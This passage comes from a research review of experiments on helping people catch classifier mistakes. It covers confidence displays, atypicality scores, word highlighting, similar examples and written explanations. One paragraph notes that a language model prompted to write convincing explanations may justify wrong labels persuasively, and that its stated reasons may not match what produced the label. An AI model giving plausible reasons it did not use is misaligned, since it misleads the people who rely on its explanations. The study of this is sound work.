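Villavicencio and colleagues tested both kinds of confidence on 192 people. Participants answered medical questions rather than labelling messages, but each question had only two possible answers. For each question, they saw a response from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and could follow its links or search the web before deciding. Four of the eight responses were wrong. Four groups of 48 participants each saw a different version: no confidence information, one stated score for the whole response, a stated score for every step of the argument,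 or words coloured by token probability.

| Confidence information | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 53% |
| One stated score | 77% | 44% |
| A stated score for each step | 82% | 49% |
| Words coloured by token probability | 88% | 42% |

None of the displays helped people catch errors. Participants rejected wrong answers most often when they saw no confidence information, although the differences are uncertain. In the paper's statistical model, the rejection rate for wrong answers was 48% without a display and between 43% and 48% with one. Colouring the words made people significantly more likely to accept the model's answer overall, with no sign that they became more selective about which answers they accepted.

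Final accuracy ranged from 62% to 66%, with no significant differences. The displays also did not significantly change how long people took or how they rated the system afterwards. Participants who saw scores for each step opened fewer links and searched the web less often than those with no display, possibly because they felt the scores were a sufficient check.

Poor confidence values may be the main reason for these results. The researchers deliberately used the values that current methods produced, and language models often remain confident when they are wrong. The experiment is therefore a fair test of displays people might encounter, but it does not show that accurate confidence values would fail too. It also does not compare stated confidence with token probabilities on equal terms, because stated confidence appeared as a bar for the whole response and token probabilities appeared as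 coloured words.

Expressing uncertainty in words may sometimes work better than showing a number. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which responses beginning "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. An impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective.

Jain and colleagues' sentence-checking project suggests a different use for confidence. They selected the sentences on which the model was least certain, then showed different parts of its output to separate groups of about 72 people. People who saw the model's verdict and confidence did significantly worse on the sentences it had misjudged than people who worked unaided. Showing the verdict alone also lowered accuracy on these sentences, but not significantly, so the confidence value itself may not have caused the harm. The value could hardly have helped much, since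 every selected sentence had fairly low confidence.

The most useful display showed only the model's search results and quotations from web pages, without its verdict or confidence. On sentences the model had judged correctly, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people working unaided. On sentences the model had misjudged, they did no worse than the unaided group (64.0% compared with 61.5%). When the researchers used majority votes from people with this evidence for the uncertain sentences and the model's answers for the rest, accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the votes came from unaided people.

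This advantage disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round, the same pool of participants raised their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and people who saw the model's full output, including its reasoning, verdict and confidence, now did significantly worse than those who worked unaided. Leaving the uncertain sentences to people still raised joint accuracy above that of the model alone, to 90.3%.

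## Signals that an input is unusual

A classifier can be highly confident about a text unlike anything in its training data, as when one labelled the fictitious karting post Motorcycles. An atypicality score is meant to flag such texts. Later research has mostly tested whether these scores identify unreliable labels, or how people treat unusual inputs without being alerted to them. Few experiments have tested how people respond when told that an input is unusual.

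### What atypicality adds to confidence

In *Beyond Confidence* (2023), Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues compared inputs that classifiers had labelled with similar confidence. The labels were right less often for atypical inputs than for typical ones, so the classifiers were more overconfident about the atypical inputs.

A made-up example shows why this could help someone looking for mistakes. Suppose a classifier labels 40 messages, each with a confidence of 0.9, and gets 36 right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. It gets 19 of the 20 typical messages right, but only 17 of the 20 atypical ones. The pie charts show the same confidence for all 40 messages, even though three of the four mistakes are among the atypical ones.

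The paper defines the atypicality of an input x as

atypicality(x) = −log (the largest value of P(x | label) among all the labels)

P(x | label) is the probability of such an input among examples with that label. An input gets a low score if it fits at least one label well. The 2011 score instead averages over all training messages, including those on other topics.

For neural networks, Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured how unusual an input is from the list of numbers that the network computes just before its output. They treated each label's training examples as a cloud of points around an average, with the same shape for every label, so the score depends on the input's distance from the nearest average. Two texts can be close on this measure even if they share few words.

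For a language model, the score is the negative log probability that the model gives to the whole prompt. A news item about Delta Air Lines preparing for bankruptcy scored 171.5, which put it among the most typical 1%. Long prompts tend to score higher than short ones because the log probabilities of the tokens add up. Cosine distance tends to be higher for short texts, because they share few words with any other text. Two reasonable scores can therefore mark different messages as unusual, and a designer has to check which kind of unusual input a score detects.

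Combining confidence with atypicality gives four kinds of prediction. The researchers expect confident labels on typical inputs to be reliable. Low confidence on a typical input suggests that the input is ambiguous, like the engine post that could have been about cars or motorcycles. A confident label on an atypical input, such as the karting post, may be a surprise failure. When confidence is low and the input is atypical, they expect both the label and the confidence value to be poor. These are only tendencies. In the earlier example, the request for a guide was labelled wrongly even though it was the most typical of the three messages and had a confidence of 0.86.

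The paper tested several models, including a neural network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another and a language model that classifies film reviews, questions and news. When the researchers grouped inputs by atypicality, accuracy fell and calibration error rose from the most typical group to the least typical. They also proved that, under idealised conditions, overconfidence grows with atypicality for logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. One explanation is that the learned weights are never exactly right, and their errors matter more when an input has extreme values. The effect is larger with less training data, which could matter for a personal classifier trained on 120 messages.

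The paper studies only classifiers and does not test whether people make better decisions when they see the score. Its main proposals do not require showing the score to users. One is to correct the confidence values differently for typical and atypical inputs, so that a user would see a single, more accurate number. That might be simpler than showing a second picture beside each message, but users could not tell whether the classifier is unsure because a message is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar.

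### How people treated unfamiliar biographies

A display that flags unusual inputs would add little if people were already more careful with them. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested how people work with a classifier on inputs that resemble its training data and on inputs that don't, which researchers call "out-of-distribution" inputs.

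In the text task, participants read short online biographies and decided whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The researchers chose these professions because a classifier easily confused them. They trained a support vector machine only on biographies of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones differed from its training data. In two other tasks, participants predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release, based on seven facts such as age and prior arrests. The researchers trained the classifiers for these tasks on older defendants and treated those under 25 or 26 as unusual.

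Each task had 1,296 participants, split evenly into six groups. After a few practice examples, everyone judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Three groups saw the classifier's label for every case, with the most important words or facts coloured. The other three saw no labels at this stage, and one of them had also received no help during practice. The table compares this unaided group with the classifier on the same cases.

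| Task | People, familiar cases | Classifier, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Classifier, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |
| Release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending within two years | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |

In the two tasks about defendants, participants agreed with the classifier roughly 10 percentage points less often on unfamiliar cases. This looks sensible, since the classifier was less accurate on those cases. With the biographies, participants agreed with it slightly more often on unfamiliar cases. The difference was usually within 2 points and was significant in only one condition, in which participants saw labels and fixed highlighting throughout.

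Liu and colleagues suggest that the short biographies left people unsure, so they relied on the classifier, while longer texts gave them enough confidence to overrule it even when it was right. Part of the result may instead be due to the short biographies being easier for people. "Agreement" in this experiment means giving the same answer as the classifier, whether or not the participant saw that answer. People in the unaided group also matched the classifier's correct labels significantly more often on short biographies, and they were more accurate on them. Similarly, the unaided groups in the other tasks agreed with the classifier less on young defendants, although they could not have been distrusting its labels because they did not see them.

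In five of the six conditions, participants agreed with correct labels significantly more often on unfamiliar biographies than on familiar ones. Among participants who saw the classifier's labels, agreement with wrong labels did not differ significantly between unfamiliar and familiar biographies, so unfamiliarity did not noticeably help them reject the classifier's mistakes.

The classifier was wrong more often on unfamiliar biographies (23.4%) than on familiar ones (15.9%). If people accept the same share of its mistakes in both cases, they will accept almost 50% more mistakes per biography on the unfamiliar ones.

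These error rates also show the limits of a simple "unfamiliar" flag. If half of a batch were short biographies and a user checked only those, the user would see 23.4 / (23.4 + 15.9) = 60% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for a random half. This gain is modest even though the researchers deliberately chose a length threshold that produced a large drop in the classifier's accuracy. Most of the labels flagged by length alone would be correct. A graded score could do better by putting the most unusual texts first.

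Liu and colleagues suggest telling people how similar an input is to the training data, but as an idea for future research. They did not show participants an atypicality score, so their results cannot show whether the fishbowl display would help.

On biographies, participants working with the classifier were less accurate than the classifier alone in every condition, on both familiar and unfamiliar cases. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases only because the classifier did worse and people accepted more of its correct labels. A warning that made people reject more labels on unfamiliar biographies could easily have lowered their accuracy further, unless it also helped them recognise which labels were wrong.

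### Telling people that an input is unusual

*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied how people rely on a model when its inputs change. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), people in that experiment relied on the model more for out-of-distribution inputs, where it performed worse. The biography experiment from the same year found a similar pattern, so it is unsafe to assume that people will become more cautious on their own.

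*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) tested methods that detect when an image, sound recording or set of motion data differs from what a health program was trained on. In an online experiment, participants saw this information as a "confidence score". High scores increased their trust in predictions and their willingness to base medical decisions on them, while low scores reduced both.

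That shows that such a score can change trust, but a person who distrusts every unusual input will also reject many correct predictions. If the score is called "confidence", someone who sees a low value may also think that the program found two answers about equally likely, when it has actually seen nothing similar. The 2011 program used a pie chart to show how likely the answers were and a fishbowl to show how unusual the input was.

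*Warnings and Endorsements*, a 2024 working paper since published in a journal, provides stronger evidence that a warning can improve decisions. DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues asked people to adjust an AI's numerical predictions. The AI could make larger errors on outliers, inputs that were not representative of its training data, so people should have adjusted those predictions more. Instead, they adjusted predictions for outliers and ordinary inputs by amounts that were too similar.

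Suppose a program's forecasts are 2 units too low on ordinary inputs and 10 units too low on outliers. Someone who adds 6 units every time is wrong by 4 units in both cases. People who see only one kind of input can settle on the right adjustment for it, but those who see a mixture have to tell the two kinds apart. In the first experiment, participants who faced a mixture deviated from the best possible prediction by 143–176% more than participants who saw only one kind.

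The second experiment tested a warning that an input's values were unusual and an "endorsement" saying that they were within the normal range. The warning alone reduced the average deviation by 35%, the endorsement alone by 28%, and both together by 49%. If the mixed groups in the two experiments started with similar errors, participants with both messages would still have deviated 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as people who saw only one kind of input. The messages would therefore have removed most of the extra error.

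The success of the endorsement suggests that it can also help to tell people when an input is normal. A list sorted by atypicality does this only indirectly, by putting ordinary inputs at the bottom. In a third experiment, the messages still worked when some inputs were only slightly outside the range of the training data, which is encouraging because real inputs are not always clearly normal or unusual.

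These results may not carry over to text classifiers. People can adjust a number slightly, but they can only keep or replace a topic label. Someone who learns that a message is unusual knows that the label is less reliable, but not which label would be right. Explaining what makes a text unusual is also harder than saying that a number is outside its normal range, since almost every message contains some new combination of words.

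None of these warnings was shown with a text classifier, so direct evidence for the atypicality display still appears to come mainly from the 2011 experiment, in which participants found more wrong labels with the fishbowl than with the control. That experiment also used the score to rank messages, whereas the later warnings appeared with inputs that people had to judge anyway.

Some researchers have proposed preparing people in advance instead of marking each input. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, have people solve selected examples, then help them generalise from these to when they should rely on the classifier. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, propose telling users how a system performs on subgroups of inputs. For the biographies, this might mean telling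 users that the classifier is right about 84% of the time on long texts and 77% on short ones.

A description like this shows people how much less reliable the labels are, which an atypicality score does not. However, measuring accuracy for a subgroup requires already having correct labels for enough of its texts. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) point out in *To Err Is AI!* that accuracy figures from one data set become unreliable when a model is used on data from elsewhere. An atypicality score needs no correct labels for the new texts, so a program can calculate it for the first message of a kind that nobody has checked.

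### Showing similar training examples

A program could also show the training texts that most resemble a message, instead of a single number. For the karting post, these might be motorcycle posts about helmets and visors. The user could then see that the classifier had learned to associate those words with motorcycles and had no examples from motor racing.

Two experiments on showing similar examples used image classifiers, so they offer a contrast rather than direct evidence about text. In the first, *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) had 149 people decide whether pictures were related to baseball and predict how a classifier would label them. Participants judged three blocks of 20 pictures, with feedback after each one. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw, with each picture, the four pictures closest to it according to the classifier's internal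 features.

| Average number of correct predictions (of 20) | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| No similar pictures | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Four similar pictures from the second block on | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

The similar pictures helped people predict the classifier's answers, significantly so in both later blocks. But the researchers had chosen the test pictures so that the classifier was right on 14 of every 20. Anyone who could recognise baseball would therefore score 14 by always predicting the correct label. Even after practice, people shown similar pictures averaged barely more than 14.

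Participants who saw the similar pictures also became worse at judging the picture itself. They correctly decided whether a picture was related to baseball 98.9% of the time in the first block, 92.4% in the second and 93.4% in the third, while the other group stayed at about 98%. In a block of 20, they went from fewer than one mistake in the first block to about one and a half in the second. The similar pictures seem to have influenced what people thought they were looking at.

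Someone checking labels without an answer key who sees four motorcycle posts beside the karting post may understand the classifier's mistake, or may start to think that the post really is about motorcycles. The experiment may exaggerate this risk, since the researchers chose many pictures whose neighbours belonged to the other category. But a wrongly labelled message, where the user needs independent judgement, may well have neighbours from the wrong category too.

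In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) suggest that similar examples need to show which features matter. Their method marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the label and links them to matching parts of training pictures. For instance, when a classifier mistakes a leopard for a cheetah, the display connects the leopard's spots to those of cheetahs in the training data. In a user experiment with ambiguous pictures, showing similar pictures appropriately adjusted people's sense of whether the classifier was right only when these parts were marked.

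For a text classifier, the equivalent would be to mark the words that a message shares with its closest training texts. In the karting post, this would mark "helmet" and "visor" but not "karting", the word that shows the label is wrong. A display for unusual messages might therefore need to mark unfamiliar words too.

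## Highlighted words as evidence for a prediction

Many text classifiers can highlight the words that most influenced a label. The relevant-word count in the 2011 experiment also relied on informative words, but a low count meant that a message contained little evidence for any label. Highlighting instead shows the evidence for the label the classifier chose, which can make a wrong label look justified.

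The three fictitious messages scored earlier show the difference. Suppose the program highlights the two words in each that most favour the chosen topic over the next most likely one. With Naive Bayes, a word's strength is the ratio of its counts for the two topics, after adding 1 to each. With the added 1, the counts for "helmet" are 16 for Motorcycles and 1 for Cars, a ratio of 16 to 1 in favour of Motorcycles.

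| Message | Wrong label | Relevant words | Highlighted words and their strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine, oil and brakes | Cars | 4 | engine (1.2), miles (1.1) |
| Karting helmet | Motorcycles | 1 | helmet (16), visor (3) |
| Recommend a guide | Computers | 0 | guide (2.5), thanks (2) |

The count of 0 for the third message is a clear warning. Highlighting still marks two words in it, because some words always rank highest, even if they are all weak evidence. An alert user may notice that "thanks" is a poor reason to label a message Computers. But in the karting message, "helmet" and "visor" look like good reasons for the label, and the word "karting", which would reveal the mistake, is again unmarked.

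The count can also help users decide which messages to open, as it may have with the short religious post in the 2011 experiment. Highlighting helps only once someone is reading a message. It usually marks words or phrases, although two experiments on film genres and medical topics marked whole sentences.

### When the program is less accurate than its users

Highlighting helps people catch mistakes only if it makes them doubt wrong labels more than right ones. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested this in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, using a program that judged how toxic, or abusive, Wikipedia comments were. First, 108 people rated 96 comments, with 54 rating each one. Then 480 other people each read 48 of the comments and estimated what share of each comment's raters had called it toxic: under 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or over 75%.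 They earned five cents for every correct answer on top of a fixed payment.

The program consisted of two neural networks. One selected words from a comment, and the other predicted the comment's toxicity from those words alone. The first network was trained to select all the toxic content but as few words as possible, so the program tended to highlight few or no words when it classified a comment as harmless.

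Participants saw one of three kinds of highlighting, or none. Full highlighting marked everything the program had selected. Partial highlighting marked only the passage that best supported the prediction. Keyword highlighting came from a separate, simpler classifier that gave each word a fixed weight regardless of context, so its highlights could conflict with the prediction.

The researchers deliberately chose many comments that the program had misjudged. On ordinary comments it picked the right quarter of the scale 86% of the time, but on the chosen comments it was right only half the time by the original labels and 37.5% of the time by the new ratings. Six groups of 80 people saw different combinations of prediction and highlighting:

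| Prediction shown | Highlighting | Correct | Too low | Too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| No | Full | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Yes | None | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Yes | Full | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
| Yes | Partial | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
| Yes | Keywords | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |
| Program alone | – | 37.5% | 39.6% | 22.9% | – |

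The paper calls the fourth and fifth columns false negatives and false positives. These and the correct answers add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so the false negatives appear to be all the estimates that were too low, and the false positives all those that were too high.

When people saw the program's prediction, adding full highlighting barely changed their accuracy (52.4%, compared with 52.5% without it) or how often they gave the same answer as the program (53.3% compared with 53.5%). The prediction itself did influence them, since people who saw neither prediction nor highlighting matched the program only 43.2% of the time. It made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

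Full highlighting did save time, cutting the average from 11.87 to 9.95 seconds per comment, or about a minute and a half over 48 comments. However, this only cancelled the delay that the prediction had caused, since people without any help took 10.16 seconds. Carton and colleagues suggest that when time is not a concern, highlighting nothing may sometimes be better, because people then have to work through each disagreement with the program.

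When people saw highlighted words without a prediction, they made, over 48 comments, about four more estimates that were too low and two fewer that were too high. Both changes were statistically significant, but the resulting three-point drop in accuracy was not.

The researchers attribute this to people concentrating on the marked text and overlooking toxic content elsewhere. For example, a sarcastic comment such as "Your edits are a gift to science" contains no insulting word, so the program may mark nothing, and a reader may conclude from the lack of marks that the comment is harmless. Highlighting might also prevent some overestimates of toxicity, for example by showing that the program found only one mild swear word in a long comment. With this shift, a moderator would remove fewer harmless comments but miss more abusive ones.

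The program's inaccuracy made this a strict test. If a program is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will probably raise their accuracy, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes. Here, someone who copied every prediction would have scored 37.5%, below the 54.4% people scored unaided. Highlighting could therefore raise accuracy only by helping people tell right predictions from wrong ones or judge the comments better themselves.

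The test also differed from ordinary use. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the program was "not entirely reliable", and its frequent mistakes may have made people unusually sceptical. The question was hard to answer from highlighted words, since people can't tell from an insult whether 40% or 60% of readers will object to it. The researchers had planned for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

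The three kinds of highlighting also did not differ significantly, even though the keywords did not necessarily reflect how the program made its predictions. The program classified about half of the comments as non-toxic, which limits what this comparison can show, because any method would have highlighted little in those comments.

### When the program is more accurate than its users

Highlighting appears to help much more when people cannot do the task themselves. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones that paid writers had invented. The classifier, a support vector machine, was 87% accurate. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews after three training examples. In one condition, the program coloured the ten words with the largest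 weights blue, using darker shades for larger weights.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| The review and its label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar training reviews, one genuine and one deceptive | 69.7% |
| The label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the program was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Adding highlighting to the label raised participants' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, but most of this gain probably came from following the labels more often. Participants who saw highlighting followed 78.7% of the labels, and 87% of the labels were correct. Following the same share at random would give an accuracy of 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71.2%, only slightly below the 72.5% that participants achieved.

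The published figures also allow an estimate of how many of the classifier's mistakes participants caught. There are only two labels, so rejecting a wrong one always gives the right answer. Participants followed 78.7% of the labels and were right 72.5% of the time, so they must have accepted about 79% of the correct labels and 74% of the wrong ones. They therefore caught about 26% of the mistakes, but also rejected about 21% of the correct labels. A set of 20 reviews had an average of 2.6 wrong labels, so participants caught fewer than one mistake per set on average. Lai and Tan likewise found no significant difference in this condition between how often people trusted correct and wrong labels.

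People working without the label were close to chance, so their own answers would probably have contradicted about half of the wrong labels. If so, highlighting raised accuracy even though people who saw it caught fewer mistakes than they would have by guessing. This is a good outcome for someone who needs the most accurate answer and cannot judge the reviews, but a poor one for someone trying to find the classifier's errors.

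Even when the program highlighted random words, participants followed 73.4% of its labels, significantly more than when it showed the label alone. The real highlighting raised this figure by another five percentage points, which Lai and Tan take as evidence that people learned something from the choice of words. Other details also made participants trust the program more. Even telling them that it was only 50% accurate had this effect, unless the researchers added that this meant 5 correct answers out of 10.

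In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review experiment, where people and the classifier were about equally accurate, the extra agreement from highlighting did not raise accuracy.

### What users think of highlighted words

People do not always find highlighted words convincing. In a small early study, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, gave 13 students printed emails that a program had sorted into four folders. The emails came from an employee of the energy company Enron. Each student worked for 15 minutes with each of three kinds of explanation:

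- a rule, such as "Put the email in folder 'Resume' if it's from" a certain person
- up to five words that supported the folder and up to five that counted against it
- the most influential similar email from the training data, with shared words highlighted

Nine students said they understood the rules best, three chose the keywords and one chose the similar emails. On a test that asked where each method would put a new email, nearly everyone answered correctly for the rules and keywords, but only four did for the similar emails. Preferences were more evenly split, with seven students favouring the rules and three favouring each of the other two methods.

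The keyword lists caused particular trouble. No student praised the words that counted against the chosen folder, and some did not understand why the program showed them. Students also objected to supporting words that seemed arbitrary. One complained about "day", "soon" and "listed", common words that may help a classifier but that a person would not consider reasons for choosing a folder.

These preferences did not correspond to better results. After the students' corrections, accuracy was 71–72% with all three kinds of explanation. The published percentages imply that 44% of the folders were wrong before the corrections and that students fixed about half of these. The answer key was the employee's own filing, which outsiders could not always guess. The study also had no version without explanations, so it cannot show whether any of them helped.

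The students made 331 comments about what was wrong with the program or how to improve it, and 53% of these were about which words it should use. This suggests that people who see the evidence often want to correct it. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) later examined what happens when people cannot make such corrections.

The analysis of their first experiment covered 178 people, who reviewed 20 emails about baseball or hockey sorted by a classifier with 76.5% accuracy. Half saw the three most influential words highlighted. Some participants could correct the label, others could name three words the program should use, and the rest could do neither. Renner's (2020) dissertation, *Designing for the Human in the Loop*, includes the same experiment and gives the detailed results.

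Highlighting increased frustration and reduced trust and willingness to use the program. The opportunity to give feedback had the opposite effects, so people were least satisfied when they saw highlighting but could not respond to it. However, the increase in frustration from highlighting did not depend significantly on whether people could give feedback. People were often frustrated because the program worked badly, and highlighting made its poor reasoning visible. Feedback reduced some of this frustration but did not make people welcome highlighting.

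Highlighting lowered trust in this experiment but raised agreement in the hotel-review experiment. A likely reason is that participants here could judge the evidence. They knew the sports well enough to identify the topic correctly in 91% of their answers; 1% were wrong and the rest were "not sure". They could also tell that some highlighted words had little to do with either sport. When they chose words themselves, 77% of their choices were not among the program's top three. By contrast, few people know whether "Chicago" or "my" is a sign of an invented hotel review.

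Lower trust is useful if it leads people to reject wrong labels, but the published results do not show whether it did. These participants could recognise almost every mistake by reading the email, so highlighting could hardly have improved their judgement, though it might have saved them time or encouraged them to check more emails.

A second experiment used the same method with a classifier that was 94.4% accurate. People were generally less frustrated, as might be expected, since the classifier had mislabelled only two of the 20 emails.

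Some participants also wrongly expected the classifier to correct its own mistakes. In the first experiment, 53% of those who had given no feedback expected it to label an email correctly the next time, even though it had just got the same email wrong. Users who believe this may see little reason to record the errors they find.

### Explaining a puzzling word

A highlighted word can be good evidence for a label even if it seems to suggest the opposite one. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, found that "problems" is more common in positive product reviews because satisfied customers write phrases such as "no more problems". "Fit" is a sign of a negative review, since people seldom mention fit unless a part doesn't fit. Someone who sees only the highlighted word may reject a correct label or invent a false explanation for it.

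The researchers developed three tools to explain such words. The first was a pie chart of how many positive and negative training reviews contained the word. The second listed 25 reviews of each kind. The third showed common phrases, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes" for the word "minutes". To find words that needed explaining, they used a language model to estimate the sentiment each word suggested and compared this with the classifier's. The language model's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with people's intuitions over 600 words.

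They tested the tools on 300 people, 50 in each of six conditions. Participants judged which sentiment a puzzling word predicted, described situations where it would predict that sentiment, and decided whether a program should treat it as strong evidence. Without a tool, they chose the right sentiment about half the time, no better than guessing.

The pie chart helped participants choose correctly, but they did not find it understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Reviews or phrases alone helped them describe realistic situations. Combining the pie chart with either of these gave the best results overall, and participants rated the combinations as more helpful without reporting a higher workload. None of the tools made participants more confident in their answers.

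However, the experiment did not test whether the tools help people catch wrong labels. Participants judged whether the program should use single words, and the correct answer was always yes, so a tool that led people to accept every word would have done well on that question.

The phrases could still help users find mistakes, because a word that usually supports a label may mean the opposite in a particular text. If a review reads "nothing but problems since March", a classifier that counts single words may treat "problems" as positive evidence. Highlighting "problems" alone would not reveal the mistake, but a user who also knows that this evidence comes from phrases like "no more problems" can see that it does not apply here.

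Another approach is to teach people about the classifier's evidence before they start. In Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, highlighting words without labels gave people a small advantage, which Lai and Tan think might have disappeared without the training examples. One participant noticed many instances of "my" and "I" in a deceptive training review and looked for the same pattern in later ones. But people struggled to interpret the highlighted words, so Lai and Tan suggested developing tutorials. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) then tested tutorials based on guidelines from scientific papers and on selected training examples with explanations.

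### Similar examples and written explanations

Showing people similar training examples may work better than highlighting words in some tasks. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises two experiments by Chen and colleagues, one with census-style facts and the other with short biographies. Similar examples were the only kind of explanation that improved people's overall performance in either experiment. With the biographies, people were most accurate on average when they saw similar examples, less accurate with highlighting, and least accurate with no help from the program. With the facts, people who saw highlighting did worse than those who had no help.

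In the hotel review task, by contrast, highlighting did slightly better than examples when people also saw the label. Agreeing with the classifier was especially valuable in that task, and reading two more reviews took extra effort. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* also tested whether AI models could stand in for human participants. This worked poorly for the biographies, because the models were already so accurate without advice that explanations could improve their accuracy only a little.

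A program can also explain a label in a sentence. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 454 people who acted as content moderators. Everyone judged the same 30 posts: ten that were easy, ten that were subtly prejudiced, and ten that looked offensive but were harmless. The last two groups were the hard posts, which a toxicity classifier had mislabelled. The explanations named the group a post targeted and the stereotype it implied, or gave a reason the post was harmless.

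Explanations by experts raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly prejudiced posts and 7.7 points on the harmless ones that looked offensive. Explanations by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, raised it by only 2.4 points on the prejudiced posts, and 60% of the model's explanations for those posts were correct. When the model described one prejudiced post as harmless, 39.8% of the people who read its explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those without an explanation.

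Unlike any classifier's, the expert explanations were always right, so they effectively gave participants the answer along with a reason. Even then, people correctly judged only 64.1% of the subtly prejudiced posts as toxic, perhaps because they disagreed with the experts about what counts as prejudice. The explanations improved accuracy, but the median time per post rose from 10.6 seconds to about 15. When participants saw only the name of the targeted group, they took almost as long, their accuracy did not improve, and more of them found the task mentally demanding.

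Current language models can write more fluent explanations, and people seem to like them. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) had 166 people compare such explanations with word highlighting for fake product reviews. The researchers had first interviewed ten people, who said they looked for contradictions, exaggerated praise and a lack of balance, which isolated words can't show well. In one review, the reviewer said they had bought the same toy for a daughter's Christmas and a son's birthday. The written explanation described this contradiction, while readers of the highlighted version had to notice it themselves.

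Participants rated the written explanations as more understandable, satisfying, trustworthy and helpful for decisions. People who gave a high score on one quality nearly always gave high scores on the others (correlations of 0.92 or higher), so the ratings may mostly reflect how much they liked the explanations overall. The experiment did not measure whether people caught more wrong labels.

They might also catch fewer mistakes, because the language model had instructions to write a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" of why it had classified the review as fake or genuine. A capable model can probably do this for a wrong label too. The model also drew on the signs of fakery that people had mentioned in the interviews, so its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the label.

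*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides some evidence of this risk, although it used visual puzzles instead of text. People solved 24.6% of the puzzles alone and 53.5–60.5% when they saw an AI's answer. Adding a heatmap, a written explanation or the answer's probability did not significantly improve accuracy over the answer alone. With written explanations, people accepted 84.2% of the right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong ones. With probabilities, these figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. The researchers present this contrast as descriptive only. Participants still rated the written explanations higher than the heatmaps for understanding (4.10 compared with 3.52).

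The evidence behind an answer may be more useful than an explanation of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI's verdict with explanations of its uncertainty and with an uncertainty number alone. In all three conditions, people overwhelmingly named the evidence as their most useful source, whether or not the AI was right. People who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less were more likely to use the evidence.

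This is what participants reported, so it does not show that the evidence made them more accurate. But it agrees with the first round of Jain and colleagues' sentence-checking project, in which search results without a verdict helped people most. Highlighting cannot provide this help because it only marks words already in the text. Someone who does not know that karting is a form of motor racing would learn more from a dictionary entry than from seeing "helmet" in a darker colour.

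## Confidence and highlighted sentences tested alone and together

*A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2021) compared four versions of a program that assigned genres to films. One showed its confidence, one highlighted text, one did both, and one did neither. Separating the effects of the two aids requires all four versions, because if people catch more mistakes when they see both aids together, it is unclear which one helped.

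### Four versions of a genre filter

The program predicted a film's genres from its Wikipedia plot summary. It had a separate classifier for each of 16 genres and assigned every genre with a probability above 50%. The researchers selected films with two or three predicted genres. Participants read the summary and said whether the film belonged to all the predicted genres, so the right answer was "no" if even one was wrong.

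The 200 participants, recruited online, each judged 40 films, ten with each version of the program. A Latin square balanced the order of the versions. In every set of ten, five predictions were right and five were wrong. Participants knew that the program made mistakes, but not how many.

The confidence version showed a coloured bar and a percentage for each predicted genre. In the highlighting version, participants could click on a genre to colour the sentences that supported it. To choose these sentences, the program ran the genre's classifier on each sentence as if it were a whole summary. If p is the resulting probability, the strength of the colour is

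strength = max(0, p − 0.5) / 0.5

A sentence with a probability of 0.8 had a strength of 0.6, and one below 0.5 stayed uncoloured. The program rounded the strengths to five levels, the lowest being "not influential".

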